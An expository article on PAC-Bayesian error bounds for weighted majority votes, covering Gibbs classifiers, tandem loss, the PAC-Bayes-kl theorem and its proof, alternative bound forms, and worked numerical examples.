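# PAC-Bayesian error bounds for weighted majority votes, and why they need no validation set

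## Weighted votes and what an error guarantee claims

In machine learning, a weighted majority vote is a classifier that combines other classifiers, called voters. Each voter proposes a label for an input and has a weight, and the label with the most total weight becomes the prediction. PAC-Bayesian theory, which Shawe-Taylor, Williamson and McAllester began in the late 1990s, provides upper limits on how often such a classifier will err on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". One can compute these limits from the same labelled examples used to choose the weights, so there is no need to follow the ordinary practice of holding some back as a validation set. The drawback is that the limits are larger than they would be for a single classifier fixed beforehand.

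Many standard methods produce votes of this kind. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, in which each voter is a decision tree grown on its own bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the data and of the same size. The trees then vote with equal weight. A random forest, defined in *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), adds more randomness to how each tree is grown, typically by letting each split use only a few randomly chosen input variables. Boosting uses unequal weights. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995) presents AdaBoost, which trains voters one after another, shifts the emphasis towards examples that earlier voters got wrong, and weights each voter according to its accuracy.

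### Voters, weights and errors

A voter $h$ is a function that takes an input and returns a label from a finite set. Inputs and their correct labels come in pairs $(X,Y)$ from a distribution $D$ that nobody knows. The learner has only a sample $S$ of $n$ such pairs, each drawn independently from $D$. The *true error* of a voter is the probability that it mislabels a fresh pair, and its *empirical error* is the fraction of the sample that it mislabels:

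$$L(h)=\mathbb{P}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\big(h(X)\neq Y\big),\qquad \hat L(h,S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\big(h(X_i)\neq Y_i\big).$$

The learner can count the second and wants to know the first. (Many papers write "risk" or "loss" for error, and "hypothesis" for voter.)

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution over the voters. PAC-Bayesian papers call this distribution the posterior, $\rho$. They set it against a prior, $\pi$, which is another distribution over the same voters, chosen without looking at the data. The vocabulary is Bayesian, but Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, warn that the link to Bayesian priors is only indirect, and nothing obliges $\rho$ to follow from $\pi$ by Bayes' rule. Given $\rho$, the weighted majority vote is

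$$\mathrm{MV}_\rho(x)=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{h:\,h(x)=y}\rho(h).$$

The same weights also define a randomised classifier, the *Gibbs classifier*. Each time it classifies an input, it draws one voter according to $\rho$ and returns that voter's label. If three voters have weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and only the first labels an e-mail spam, the weighted vote returns "not spam" because the other two have a combined weight of 0.60. The Gibbs classifier returns "spam" with probability 0.40, so it may give different labels if it classifies the same e-mail twice.

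Hardly anyone wants to deploy the Gibbs classifier, because it can give different answers for the same input. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient should receive one reproducible answer. The Gibbs classifier matters because its error rate is the weighted average of the voters' error rates, $\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[L(h)]$. This average is easy to handle mathematically, and the central PAC-Bayesian theorem bounds it. The majority vote's error is not an average of the voters' error rates, and it can be far below the Gibbs error or somewhat above it.

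### When voting helps

Suppose three voters with equal weights choose between two labels. Each errs on 20 percent of inputs, and their errors are independent. The vote errs when at least two of them err:

$$\underbrace{3\times 0.2^2\times 0.8}_{\text{exactly two err}}+\underbrace{0.2^3}_{\text{all three err}}=0.096+0.008=0.104.$$

So the vote errs 10.4 percent of the time, about half as often as any of its members. With five such voters, it errs 5.8 percent of the time. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, calls this the cancellation of errors and compares it to a consultation among medical experts. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011), a survey, restates Hansen and Salamon's 1990 result that if the voters err independently and their average error rate on an example is below one half, the vote's expected error on that example goes to zero as voters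 are added. The survey notes that such assumptions rarely hold in practice.

If the three voters are instead identical, they all make the same mistakes, so the majority vote errs 20 percent of the time, as each voter does. Adding a thousand more copies would not lower that rate.

The vote can be more accurate than it is with independent voters, and less accurate than it is with identical ones. If the three voters each err on 20 percent of inputs but never on the same input, the vote is always right. Germain and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which slightly less than half of the weight is wrong on every input. The Gibbs classifier then errs almost half the time, but the vote is always right. Overlapping errors can also make the vote worse than its voters. If each pair of voters errs together on a different tenth of the inputs, each voter still errs 20 percent of the time, but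 the vote errs 30 percent of the time.

Individual error rates therefore do not determine how accurate a vote is. We also need to measure how much the voters' errors overlap. The most useful measure here is the *tandem loss*, the probability that two voters drawn independently from the posterior both err on the same example.

Experiments with decision trees show how much the overlap matters. Both of Breiman's papers and *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) use the letter-recognition data, on which a classifier must tell 26 capital letters apart.

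| Method | Experiment | Trees in the vote | Error of one tree | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | Breiman, 1996 | 50 | 12.6% | 6.4% |
| Bagging | Schapire and colleagues, 1998 | 1,000 | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| AdaBoost | Schapire and colleagues, 1998 | 1,000 | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Random forest | Breiman, 2001 | 100 | 19.8% | 3.5% |

In the last row, the trees in the forest are individually much worse than the single trees in the bagging experiments, yet their vote is better. The comparison is rough, since the experiments grew and pruned their trees differently. According to Breiman, a forest's accuracy depends on the strength of the trees and the correlation between them, and random splits give up some strength to reduce the correlation. In his earlier paper, he notes that bagging works for unstable procedures, where a small change in the data produces a quite different classifier.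 Nearest-neighbour methods are stable, so their bootstrap copies come out nearly alike, and bagging them gains little or does slight harm.

Near-identical voters are a problem in current ensembles of language models. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) took trading calls from three models and measured a correlation of 0.96 between their errors. The majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent if the errors had been independent, and the three models were equivalent to about 1.03 independent voters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied a less redundant panel of ten models acting as judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel carried as much information as roughly 3.5 independent models.

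A majority vote with equal weights can even score lower than one of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a 15-model majority scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. When several models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Putting all the weight on the best model would have matched its score of 0.905, but identifying that model requires labelled data, and using data this way creates another problem.

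### Why the error on the data used to choose the weights is too low

For a voter $h$ fixed before the sample is drawn, the empirical error is an unbiased estimate of the true error. Seldin explains this by noting that new examples and sample examples are exchangeable for a fixed $h$, because any new example could just as well have been in the sample in place of one that was. They are no longer exchangeable once someone uses the sample to pick $h$, because a different sample might have led to a different pick.

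This effect can be large. Suppose 100 voters guess at random between two labels, so that each has a true error of 50 percent, and each is scored on 20 examples. A given voter has about a 2 percent chance of making five mistakes or fewer, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 88 percent. The best scorer will therefore usually have an apparent error of 25 percent or less, even though its true error is 50 percent. Seldin compares this to a trial in which each archer takes one shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye and be sent to the competition.

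Choosing weights by performance on a sample is a milder form of picking the single best voter. Spreading the weight over several voters that did well reduces the effect of any one voter's luck, but the group still did better on this sample than it will on the next. The PAC-Bayesian correction for this gap grows with the distance between the chosen weights and the prior.

The gap can be even wider if the voters were trained on the same sample. In the AdaBoost run of Schapire and colleagues, the vote of the first five trees made no errors on the training data but misclassified 8.4 percent of the test data.

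### The two jobs of a validation set

The usual remedy is to withhold some labelled examples from the training of every voter. This validation set can help to choose among models, such as those with different numbers of trees or different weightings. It can also help to certify a model already chosen, by providing an unbiased estimate of its error and, with a little more work, an upper limit on that error.

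The same examples cannot be used both to choose a model and to estimate its error without a correction. If someone compares 20 models on the validation set and keeps the best, its validation error tends to underestimate its true error, because the selection favours models that happened to do well on those examples. Seldin insists that a data set's role depends on its use, not its name. In his example, an analyst evaluates a nearest-neighbour classifier on a test set, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead and keeps it because its test error is lower. The analyst has now used the test set to select a model, so the network's error on it is no longer unbiased. The analyst needs fresh examples or a bound that accounts for the number of candidates compared.

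Holding out examples to choose a vote's weights or to certify its error leaves fewer for training the voters, which may hurt when labels are scarce. A bound that holds for weights chosen on the same examples it counts errors on is attractive because it can certify the vote without held-out data. But "no validation set" can mean that none is needed to certify the vote or that none is needed to choose its weights, and a bound that certifies a vote reasonably well may still be a poor guide to choosing the weights.

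### What a guarantee covers

An error guarantee for a weighted vote has the form

$$\mathbb{P}_{S\sim D^n}\Big(L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le B(S,\delta)\Big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $B(S,\delta)$ is a number computed from the sample, and $\delta$, the *confidence parameter*, is the probability with which the bound may fail. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, the true error is at most $B(S,\delta)$.

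The probability is over the random draw of the sample. With $\delta=0.05$, if many teams each drew their own $n$ examples and computed the bound, at most about one in twenty would get a number below the true error of its vote. A team cannot tell from its own sample whether it is one of the unlucky ones. Its bound can be far too low, just as someone who saw only a thousand heads in a row from a fair coin would be badly wrong about the coin.

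A valid guarantee can be useless. An upper bound of 1 or more on the error rate holds for every classifier, and researchers call such bounds vacuous.

The guarantee assumes that the examples in $S$ are independent draws from one distribution $D$ and that future inputs also come from $D$. Seldin's illustration is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Its accuracy could drop dramatically, and a bound computed on the newspaper text would not apply to its error rate on Twitter. The bound makes no allowance for drift, so even a small change in the distribution voids the guarantee. Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average error over $D$, so a vote with a certified error of 5 percent may err far more often on some small group of inputs.

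### A running example

A small ensemble is enough to compare the bounds numerically. It has 100 voters, all fixed before the learner sees the $n=1{,}000$ labelled examples. The uniform prior gives each voter weight 0.01. After seeing the examples, the learner gives 10 voters posterior weight 0.1 each and the other 90 weight zero. The confidence parameter is $\delta=0.05$. On these examples, the empirical Gibbs error is 0.10, the empirical tandem loss is 0.03, and the weighted vote's error rate is 0.04.

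Many patterns of mistakes would produce these figures. Here is one.

| Voters in error (of the 10) | Number of examples | Does the vote err? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | no |
| 1 | 260 | no |
| 2 | 100 | no |
| 3 | 100 | no |
| 6 | 40 | yes |

Of the ten voters' 10,000 votes, 1,000 are wrong, so the Gibbs error is 0.10. The tandem loss is the average, over the 1,000 examples, of the chance that two independently drawn voters (possibly the same voter twice) both err. That chance is $(k/10)^2$ on an example where $k$ of the ten voters err, and the average is 0.03. The majority vote is wrong only on the 40 examples in the last row.

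These voters are neither identical nor independent. Ten identical voters with an error of 0.10 would have a tandem loss of 0.10, and their vote would have the same error. Ten independent voters with that error would have a tandem loss of 0.019, and their vote would err on fewer than 2 examples in 1,000, even if every tie counted as an error. The actual vote errs on 40 in 1,000. This empirical error of 0.04 was measured on the same examples that were used to choose the ten voters, so it cannot be used to estimate the true error without a correction for that choice.

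## The theorem that bounds the average voter's error

The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem bounds the Gibbs error, which is the weighted average of the voters' error rates. It uses the Gibbs error measured on the sample to give a range for the true Gibbs error. *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Seeger, 2002) gave the theorem its present form, and *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2004) tightened it to the version that recent papers state.

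### The statement

Take any prior $\pi$ that does not depend on the sample, and any confidence parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample $S$, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\hat L(h,S)]\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[L(h)]\Big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\rho$ is the average over voters drawn from $\rho$. The left side measures how far the empirical Gibbs error is from the true one, and the right side bounds this distance unless we draw an unlucky sample.

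The guarantee covers all posteriors at once. A learner can try ten thousand weightings on the sample, keep the one with the lowest bound and still quote that bound at the original confidence. Unlike with a validation set, the number of candidates tried does not enter. What enters is the distance of the final weights from the prior, which the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\sum_{h}\rho(h)\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}.$$

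This KL penalty is zero when the posterior equals the prior and positive otherwise. A voter with no posterior weight adds nothing to the sum, but one with posterior weight and no prior weight makes the sum infinite. The prior must therefore give some weight to every voter the learner might use.

If the prior is uniform over $M$ voters and the posterior is uniform over $k$ of them, the penalty is $\ln(M/k)$. In the running example, that is $\ln(100/10)=\ln 10\approx 2.30$. Putting all the weight on one voter would double it to $\ln 100\approx 4.61$. Because the penalty grows logarithmically, even picking one voter out of a million raises it to only 13.8.

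Seldin splits the penalty into two parts, which makes it easier to see why a spread-out posterior is cheaper:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}\Big]-H(\rho),\qquad H(\rho)=-\sum_h\rho(h)\ln\rho(h).$$

The average of $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ is high when the posterior favours voters that the prior thought unlikely. The entropy $H(\rho)$, which is subtracted from this average, is high when the posterior spreads its weight evenly. If two voters make equally many mistakes on the sample, sharing the weight between them therefore lowers the bound. Seldin contrasts this with bounds based on the VC dimension, an older measure of how rich a whole class of classifiers is. Those bounds set the complexity penalty in advance for the whole class, whereas the PAC-Bayes penalty depends on the posterior actually chosen.

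The distance on the left side of the theorem is the binary kl, the same divergence between two coins, one with bias $q$ and the other with bias $p$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}+q\ln\frac{q}{p}.$$

The divergence $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ is a natural way to compare error rates because it bounds the probability of a misleading sample. If a voter's true error is $p$, the probability that it errs on exactly a fraction $q$ of $n$ examples is at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)}$ and at least that bound divided by $n+1$. For a voter that guesses at random between two labels, the probability of exactly five mistakes in 20 examples is 0.015, and the upper bound is 0.073.

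The same gap between true and empirical error gives a larger binary kl divergence when both error rates are closer to zero. The divergence is 0.005 for a true error of 0.50 and an empirical error of 0.45, 0.011 for 0.15 and 0.10, and 0.051 for 0.05 and 0. The theorem makes use of the fact that a sample is much less likely to underestimate the error rate by five percentage points when errors are rare.

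### The proof

Standard results limit how far the empirical error strays from the true error for a voter fixed in advance, but not for one picked using the sample. The proof therefore moves from an average over $\rho$ to an average over $\pi$. It uses the function

$$f(h,S)=n\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(h,S)\,\big\|\,L(h)\big),$$

which is large for a voter whose empirical error is far from its true error.

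The move from $\rho$ to $\pi$ is the *change-of-measure inequality*. For any sample and any posterior,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[f(h,S)]\le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{f(h,S)}\big].$$

To derive the inequality, we write $f$ as $\ln e^f$ and multiply inside the logarithm by $\frac{\rho}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\pi}{\rho}$, which is 1. The factor $\rho/\pi$ gives the KL penalty and leaves $\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[\ln\big(\frac{\pi}{\rho}e^f\big)\big]$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so we can bound this term by moving the logarithm outside the average. Then $\rho$ cancels, leaving an average over $\pi$. In *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016) trace the inequality to a 1975 formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which states that the KL divergence is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_\rho[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^f]$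 over all functions $f$.

The inequality is plain arithmetic that holds for every sample, so the argument has not yet used the sample's randomness. Equality holds for the posterior proportional to $\pi(h)e^{f(h,S)}$, which shifts weight toward the most misleading voters. The inequality therefore covers even the worst posterior anyone could pick.

Chance comes in through the quantity $Z(S)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{f(h,S)}]$, which depends on the sample but not on the posterior. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative random quantity can be far above its mean, and it gives

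$$\mathbb{P}_S\Big(Z(S)\ge \tfrac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}[Z(S)]\Big)\le\delta.$$

The theorem can fail only at this step. A single event about one number covers every posterior, so the proof needs no union bound, which would add up a separate chance of failure for each candidate. The argument therefore also works for infinitely many voters.

The mean of $Z$ is a double average, first over the prior for a given sample and then over samples. The proof exchanges the two:

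$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{f(h,S)}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[e^{f(h,S)}\big].$$

This is the step that requires the prior $\pi$ to be independent of the sample. The exchange is valid because $\pi$ is the same distribution for every sample.

After the exchange, the inner average concerns a single voter that was fixed before the sample was drawn. Its number of mistakes $k$ follows a binomial distribution, so the average is a sum over $k$ from 0 to $n$. The voter's true error appears both in the probability of $k$ mistakes and in $e^{f}$, and it cancels exactly:

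$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[e^{f(h,S)}\big]=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom nk\Big(\frac kn\Big)^{k}\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)^{n-k}.$$

This holds for a voter whose true error is strictly between 0 and 1. At 0 or 1, the average is 1. Each term is the probability that a coin with bias $k/n$ lands heads exactly $k$ times in $n$ tosses, so no term exceeds 1 and the sum is at most $n+1$. Most terms are far smaller than 1. Maurer used Stirling's approximation for factorials to show that the sum lies between $\sqrt n$ and $2\sqrt n$ once $n\ge 8$, and others checked the upper limit for smaller $n$ by direct calculation. For $n=1{,}000$, the sum is about 40.3, against an upper limit of 63.2.

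Putting the steps together, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all posteriors,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(h,S)\|L(h))\big]\le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

The left side is still an average of divergences, one per voter, whereas the theorem concerns the divergence between two averages. Binary kl is jointly convex in its two arguments, so by a second use of Jensen's inequality, the divergence between the averages is at most the average of the divergences. Dividing by $n$ completes the proof.

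Maurer names Markov's inequality as the loosest step in the proof. The factor $\sqrt n$ is harder to remove, because the sum has a lower limit of $\sqrt n$, so any proof without this factor would need a quite different approach. Some bounds reduce or eliminate the dependence on $\ln n$, but they multiply the KL penalty by a constant above 1, which makes them worse when the penalty is large. For a single voter fixed beforehand, Seldin gives a more direct derivation that needs only $\ln(1/\delta)$. That derivation does not carry over to PAC-Bayes, so some of the bound's size comes from the method of proof, not from how far the weights moved.

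### From the inequality to an error limit

To get a number out of the theorem, write $\hat g$ for the empirical Gibbs error, $g$ for the true one and $\varepsilon$ for the right-hand side. In the running example,

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\ln 10+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{1000}}{0.05}}{1000}\approx\frac{2.303+7.143}{1000}\approx 0.00945.$$

Moving the weights from 100 voters to ten adds 2.30 to the numerator, requiring 95 percent confidence adds $\ln 20\approx 3.00$, and the technical factor $2\sqrt n$ adds 4.15, more than either of the other two.

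The theorem now reads $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|g)\le 0.00945$, and the upper limit on the true Gibbs error is the largest $g$ that satisfies it. No formula gives this $g$ directly, but it is easy to find numerically. As $g$ rises from 0.10, the divergence rises steadily from zero, so repeated halving of an interval closes in on the answer. Starting from the interval between 0.10 and 0.50:

| Trial value of $g$ | $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\Vert g)$ | Compared with 0.00945 | Interval that remains |
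|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3000 | 0.1163 | too large | 0.1000 to 0.3000 |
| 0.2000 | 0.0367 | too large | 0.1000 to 0.2000 |
| 0.1500 | 0.0109 | too large | 0.1000 to 0.1500 |
| 0.1250 | 0.0030 | too small | 0.1250 to 0.1500 |
| 0.1375 | 0.0065 | too small | 0.1375 to 0.1500 |
| 0.1438 | 0.0086 | too small | 0.1438 to 0.1500 |

A few more halvings give 0.146, so with 95 percent confidence, the true Gibbs error of the ten voters is at most 14.6 percent, compared with 10 percent on the sample. This bounds the average voter's error, and bounding the majority vote's error takes another inequality.

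The KL penalty has a fairly small effect on the limit here. If the learner had kept the uniform prior weights and found the same empirical Gibbs error, the limit would be 0.140. If it had put all the weight on a single voter with an error of 0.10, the limit would be 0.152. Replacing $2\sqrt n$ with the exact sum of 40.3 lowers the running example's limit only to 0.145.

Searching below $\hat g$ instead of above it gives a lower limit. Both limits hold on the same event, so using them together does not reduce the confidence level. The lower limit is 0.064 in the running example. For an empirical Gibbs error of 0.30, a KL penalty of 5, and the same $n$ and $\delta$, Germain and colleagues find that the true Gibbs error lies between 0.233 and 0.373.

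### Looser forms and what they are for

Inverting the binary kl gives the tightest bound the theorem allows, but makes it hard to see how the bound depends on $n$ and the weights. Several looser forms are easier to read or optimise.

The simplest uses Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge 2(p-q)^2$, which turns the theorem into

$$g\le \hat g+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

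This is the square-root form associated with McAllester. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) gives a version with slightly larger constants, with $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln n+2$ over $2n-1$ under the root. The square-root form makes the parts of the bound easy to see, but it adds the same amount to $\hat g$ whether $\hat g$ is 0.5 or zero.

Thiemann and colleagues wanted a bound that a computer could minimise over the weights. The kl form is awkward for this because the resulting limit on $g$ is not convex in $\rho$, so a search can get stuck at weights that are only locally best. They start from a sharper relative of Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge (p-q)^2/(2p)$ for $q<p$, which gives $g-\hat g\le\sqrt{2g\varepsilon}$. The true error $g$ is now on both sides and under a root. For any $\lambda>0$, however, $\sqrt{2g\varepsilon}$ is at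 most $\frac{\lambda}{2}g+\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}$. Substituting this and collecting the terms in $g$ gives the PAC-Bayes-$\lambda$ inequality, for $\lambda$ between 0 and 2:

$$g\le\frac{\hat g+\varepsilon/\lambda}{1-\lambda/2}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between errors on the sample and distance from the prior, which enters through $\varepsilon$. A small $\lambda$ makes the penalty expensive and keeps the weights near the prior, and a larger one lets them follow the data. With $\lambda$ fixed, the right side is convex in $\rho$. With $\rho$ fixed, the best value is

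$$\lambda=\frac{2}{\sqrt{2\hat g/\varepsilon+1}+1},$$

which is 0.35 in the running example. The learner may use this value even though it depends on the sample, because the inequality holds for all $\lambda$ at once. It follows from the kl theorem by algebra, so no new chance of failure arises.

Catoni's bound differs from the others here in that it does not follow from the kl theorem. It comes from running the same proof with another function in place of $f$. A general theorem that Germain and others published in 2009, and that Bastian and colleagues restate, leaves this function open, and choosing it suitably recovers most of the known PAC-Bayesian bounds. For Catoni's, fix a constant $C>0$ and take

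$$f(h,S)=n\Big[-\ln\big(1-L(h)(1-e^{-C})\big)-C\,\hat L(h,S)\Big].$$

Each example contributes a factor $e^{-C}$ to $e^f$ if the voter errs on it, and 1 otherwise. The average of that factor is $1-L(h)(1-e^{-C})$, which the logarithmic term cancels. The sum that Maurer had to bound by $2\sqrt n$ is therefore replaced by exactly 1, and the result is

$$g\le\frac{1-\exp\Big(-C\hat g-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)}{1-e^{-C}}.$$

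But the learner must fix $C$ before seeing the sample. In the running example, happening to choose $C=0.33$ gives a limit of 0.134, below the 0.146 from the kl form, but $C=1$ gives 0.158 and $C=0.1$ gives 0.160. Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) handles such parameters with a union bound over a countable list of values. If the learner lists 20 candidates for $C$ in advance and gives each an equal share of $\delta$, this adds $\ln 20\approx 3.0$ to the numerator. The limit is then about 0.143, still slightly better than the kl form, provided that one candidate is close to 0.4.

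For the running example, the forms compare as follows.

| Form | Limit on the Gibbs error | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Binary kl, inverted numerically | 0.146 | certifying weights already chosen |
| PAC-Bayes-$\lambda$, with $\lambda=0.35$ | 0.154 | choosing weights |
| Square root, with Maurer's constant | 0.169 | reading off the size of the margin |
| Square root, as in McAllester | 0.184 | historical |
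| Catoni, with $C=0.33$ fixed in advance | 0.134 | certifying or choosing weights, if $C$ suits the data |
| Catoni, with $C=1$ fixed in advance | 0.158 | the same |

### Slow and fast rates

The square-root margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, apart from the slowly growing logarithm, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. This slow rate is the best one can expect when voters make a fair number of mistakes, since the fraction of mistakes in a sample fluctuates on the same scale.

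When there are few mistakes, the fluctuations are smaller too. A further relaxation of the kl form, which Seldin gives, separates the two regimes:

$$g\le\hat g+\sqrt{2\hat g\,\varepsilon}+2\varepsilon.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $1/n$, the square-root term shrinks at the slow rate, $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the last term at the fast rate, $1/n$. If $\hat g$ is zero, the slow term vanishes. The next table gives the gap between the empirical Gibbs error and the upper bound on the true Gibbs error, with the KL penalty fixed at $\ln 10$ and $\delta$ at 0.05.

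| Examples | Margin by kl inversion, $\hat g=0$ | Margin by kl inversion, $\hat g=0.10$ | Margin by square root, any $\hat g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0094 | 0.0462 | 0.0687 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0144 | 0.0230 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0047 | 0.0077 |

Ten times as much data cuts the margin about ninefold in the column for zero errors and about threefold in the others. The square-root form does not capture the fast rate, and at 1,000 examples its margin for an error-free posterior is seven times too wide.

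The fast term is larger than the slow term only while $\hat g$ is below $2\varepsilon$, or about 0.019 in the running example. Few ensembles have voters with an average error that low. The trees in Breiman's random forest on the letter-recognition data each erred on about 20 percent of inputs, so a bound on their average error would shrink at the slow rate however accurate the whole forest was. The table is also optimistic in holding the KL penalty fixed. Maurer expects the penalty to grow with the sample in most machine-learning problems, because a larger sample justifies moving further from the prior.

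### Origins

Alquier (2021) dates the first PAC-Bayesian bounds to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's 1997 paper on a Bayesian estimator and McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998). The aim was to combine Bayesian methods with PAC guarantees. Bayesian methods let a researcher build in knowledge through a prior, but their guarantees usually assume that the prior is right, which PAC guarantees do not. The new bounds hold even if the prior is badly wrong, which only makes the penalty larger.

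The simplest result in McAllester's 1998 paper concerns a countable set of voters. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every voter satisfies

$$L(h)\le\hat L(h,S)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

The proof gives each voter a share of $\delta$ in proportion to its prior weight and adds up the probabilities of failure. Because the inequality holds for all voters at once, it can be averaged over any posterior, and the resulting bound is surprisingly tight for small ensembles. In the running example, it bounds the Gibbs error by 0.162, compared with 0.169 for the later square-root form. If both use binary kl, the bounds are 0.141 and 0.146. With a uniform prior and equal posterior weights, the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem is tighter only when the posterior covers more than $2\sqrt n$ voters, which is 63 here.

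The later theorem can also handle a continuous family of voters. The simple inequality is useless there because each voter has prior probability zero, which makes $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ infinite. McAllester replaced this term with the KL divergence, which stays finite as long as the posterior is spread out too. Even for countable sets, McAllester expected a gain where the posterior covers exponentially many voters with similar error rates, as in mixtures of decision trees.

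In 2002, Seeger put the binary kl on the left side and gave a much shorter proof based on convex duality, the idea behind the change-of-measure step. Versions from that period had $\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}$ or a similar term, which Maurer replaced with $\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}$ in 2004. Maurer called the improvement "not spectacular, but significant". With 10,000 examples, a bound of the same numerical value that could previously fail with probability 1 in 100 now fails with probability below 1 in 10,000. The general theorem of 2009 then combined these results into one proof.

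All of these theorems bound the error of a classifier that picks a voter at random. In 2003, McAllester thought that averaging the voters' predictions should do better than picking one voter, but he listed proving a better guarantee for the average as an open problem.

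## Why the prior is fixed before the data and the weights are not

The learner can use the same examples to choose the weights and to bound the error of the resulting vote, because the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem covers every posterior at once, with a KL penalty for posteriors that differ from the prior. The theorem does require the prior to be fixed before the learner sees those examples. A learner who chose the prior afterwards could set it equal to the weights, which would reduce the KL penalty to zero, but the resulting bound would not be valid.

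The theorem's bound holds for all posteriors at once, even the one that looks best by luck, except on a single set of unlucky samples with probability at most $\delta$. A guarantee for each posterior separately would be much weaker, because each posterior could have its own set of unlucky samples, and a learner who picks the best-looking posterior tends to pick one for which the sample at hand is unlucky. For example, each of the 100 guessing voters is unlikely to look good on a given sample, but the best of them usually does. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) expresses the simultaneous guarantee in its notation by taking the worst posterior for each sample before averaging over samples.

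*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) presents the bound as a protocol between a learner and a verifier. The learner gives the verifier a prior, the verifier draws the examples, the learner uses them to choose a posterior, and the verifier computes the bound. The verifier doesn't need to know how the learner chose the posterior, only that the learner supplied the prior before the examples were drawn. The sample size and $\delta$ must also be fixed in advance, so a team that keeps collecting examples until the bound is low enough needs a different theorem.

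### Sharing out the chance of failure

With a finite or countable set of voters, a union bound is enough to show where the penalty comes from. For one voter fixed beforehand, the probability that its empirical error falls below its true error with a binary kl of at least $a$ is at most $e^{-na}$. Seldin treats $\delta$ as a "confidence budget" to divide among the voters. If voter $h$ gets the share $\delta\pi(h)$, setting $e^{-na}=\delta\pi(h)$ gives its margin:

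$$a=\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}.$$

The shares add up to $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, no voter's empirical error is below its true error by more than that voter's margin. The bound therefore holds for whichever voter the learner picks. In the running example, each of the 100 voters gets a failure probability of 0.0005, which puts $\ln 2{,}000\approx 7.60$ in the numerator, compared with 3.00 for a single voter fixed in advance. The difference is $\ln 100\approx 4.61$, which equals $\ln(1/\pi(h))$.

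That is also the KL penalty of a posterior with all its weight on $h$. For such a posterior, the two bounds differ only by the term $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, which the union bound avoids. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) links this gap to an open problem that Langford posed in 2002, and *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) still calls it an open question whether PAC-Bayes bounds can be as tight as the union bound.

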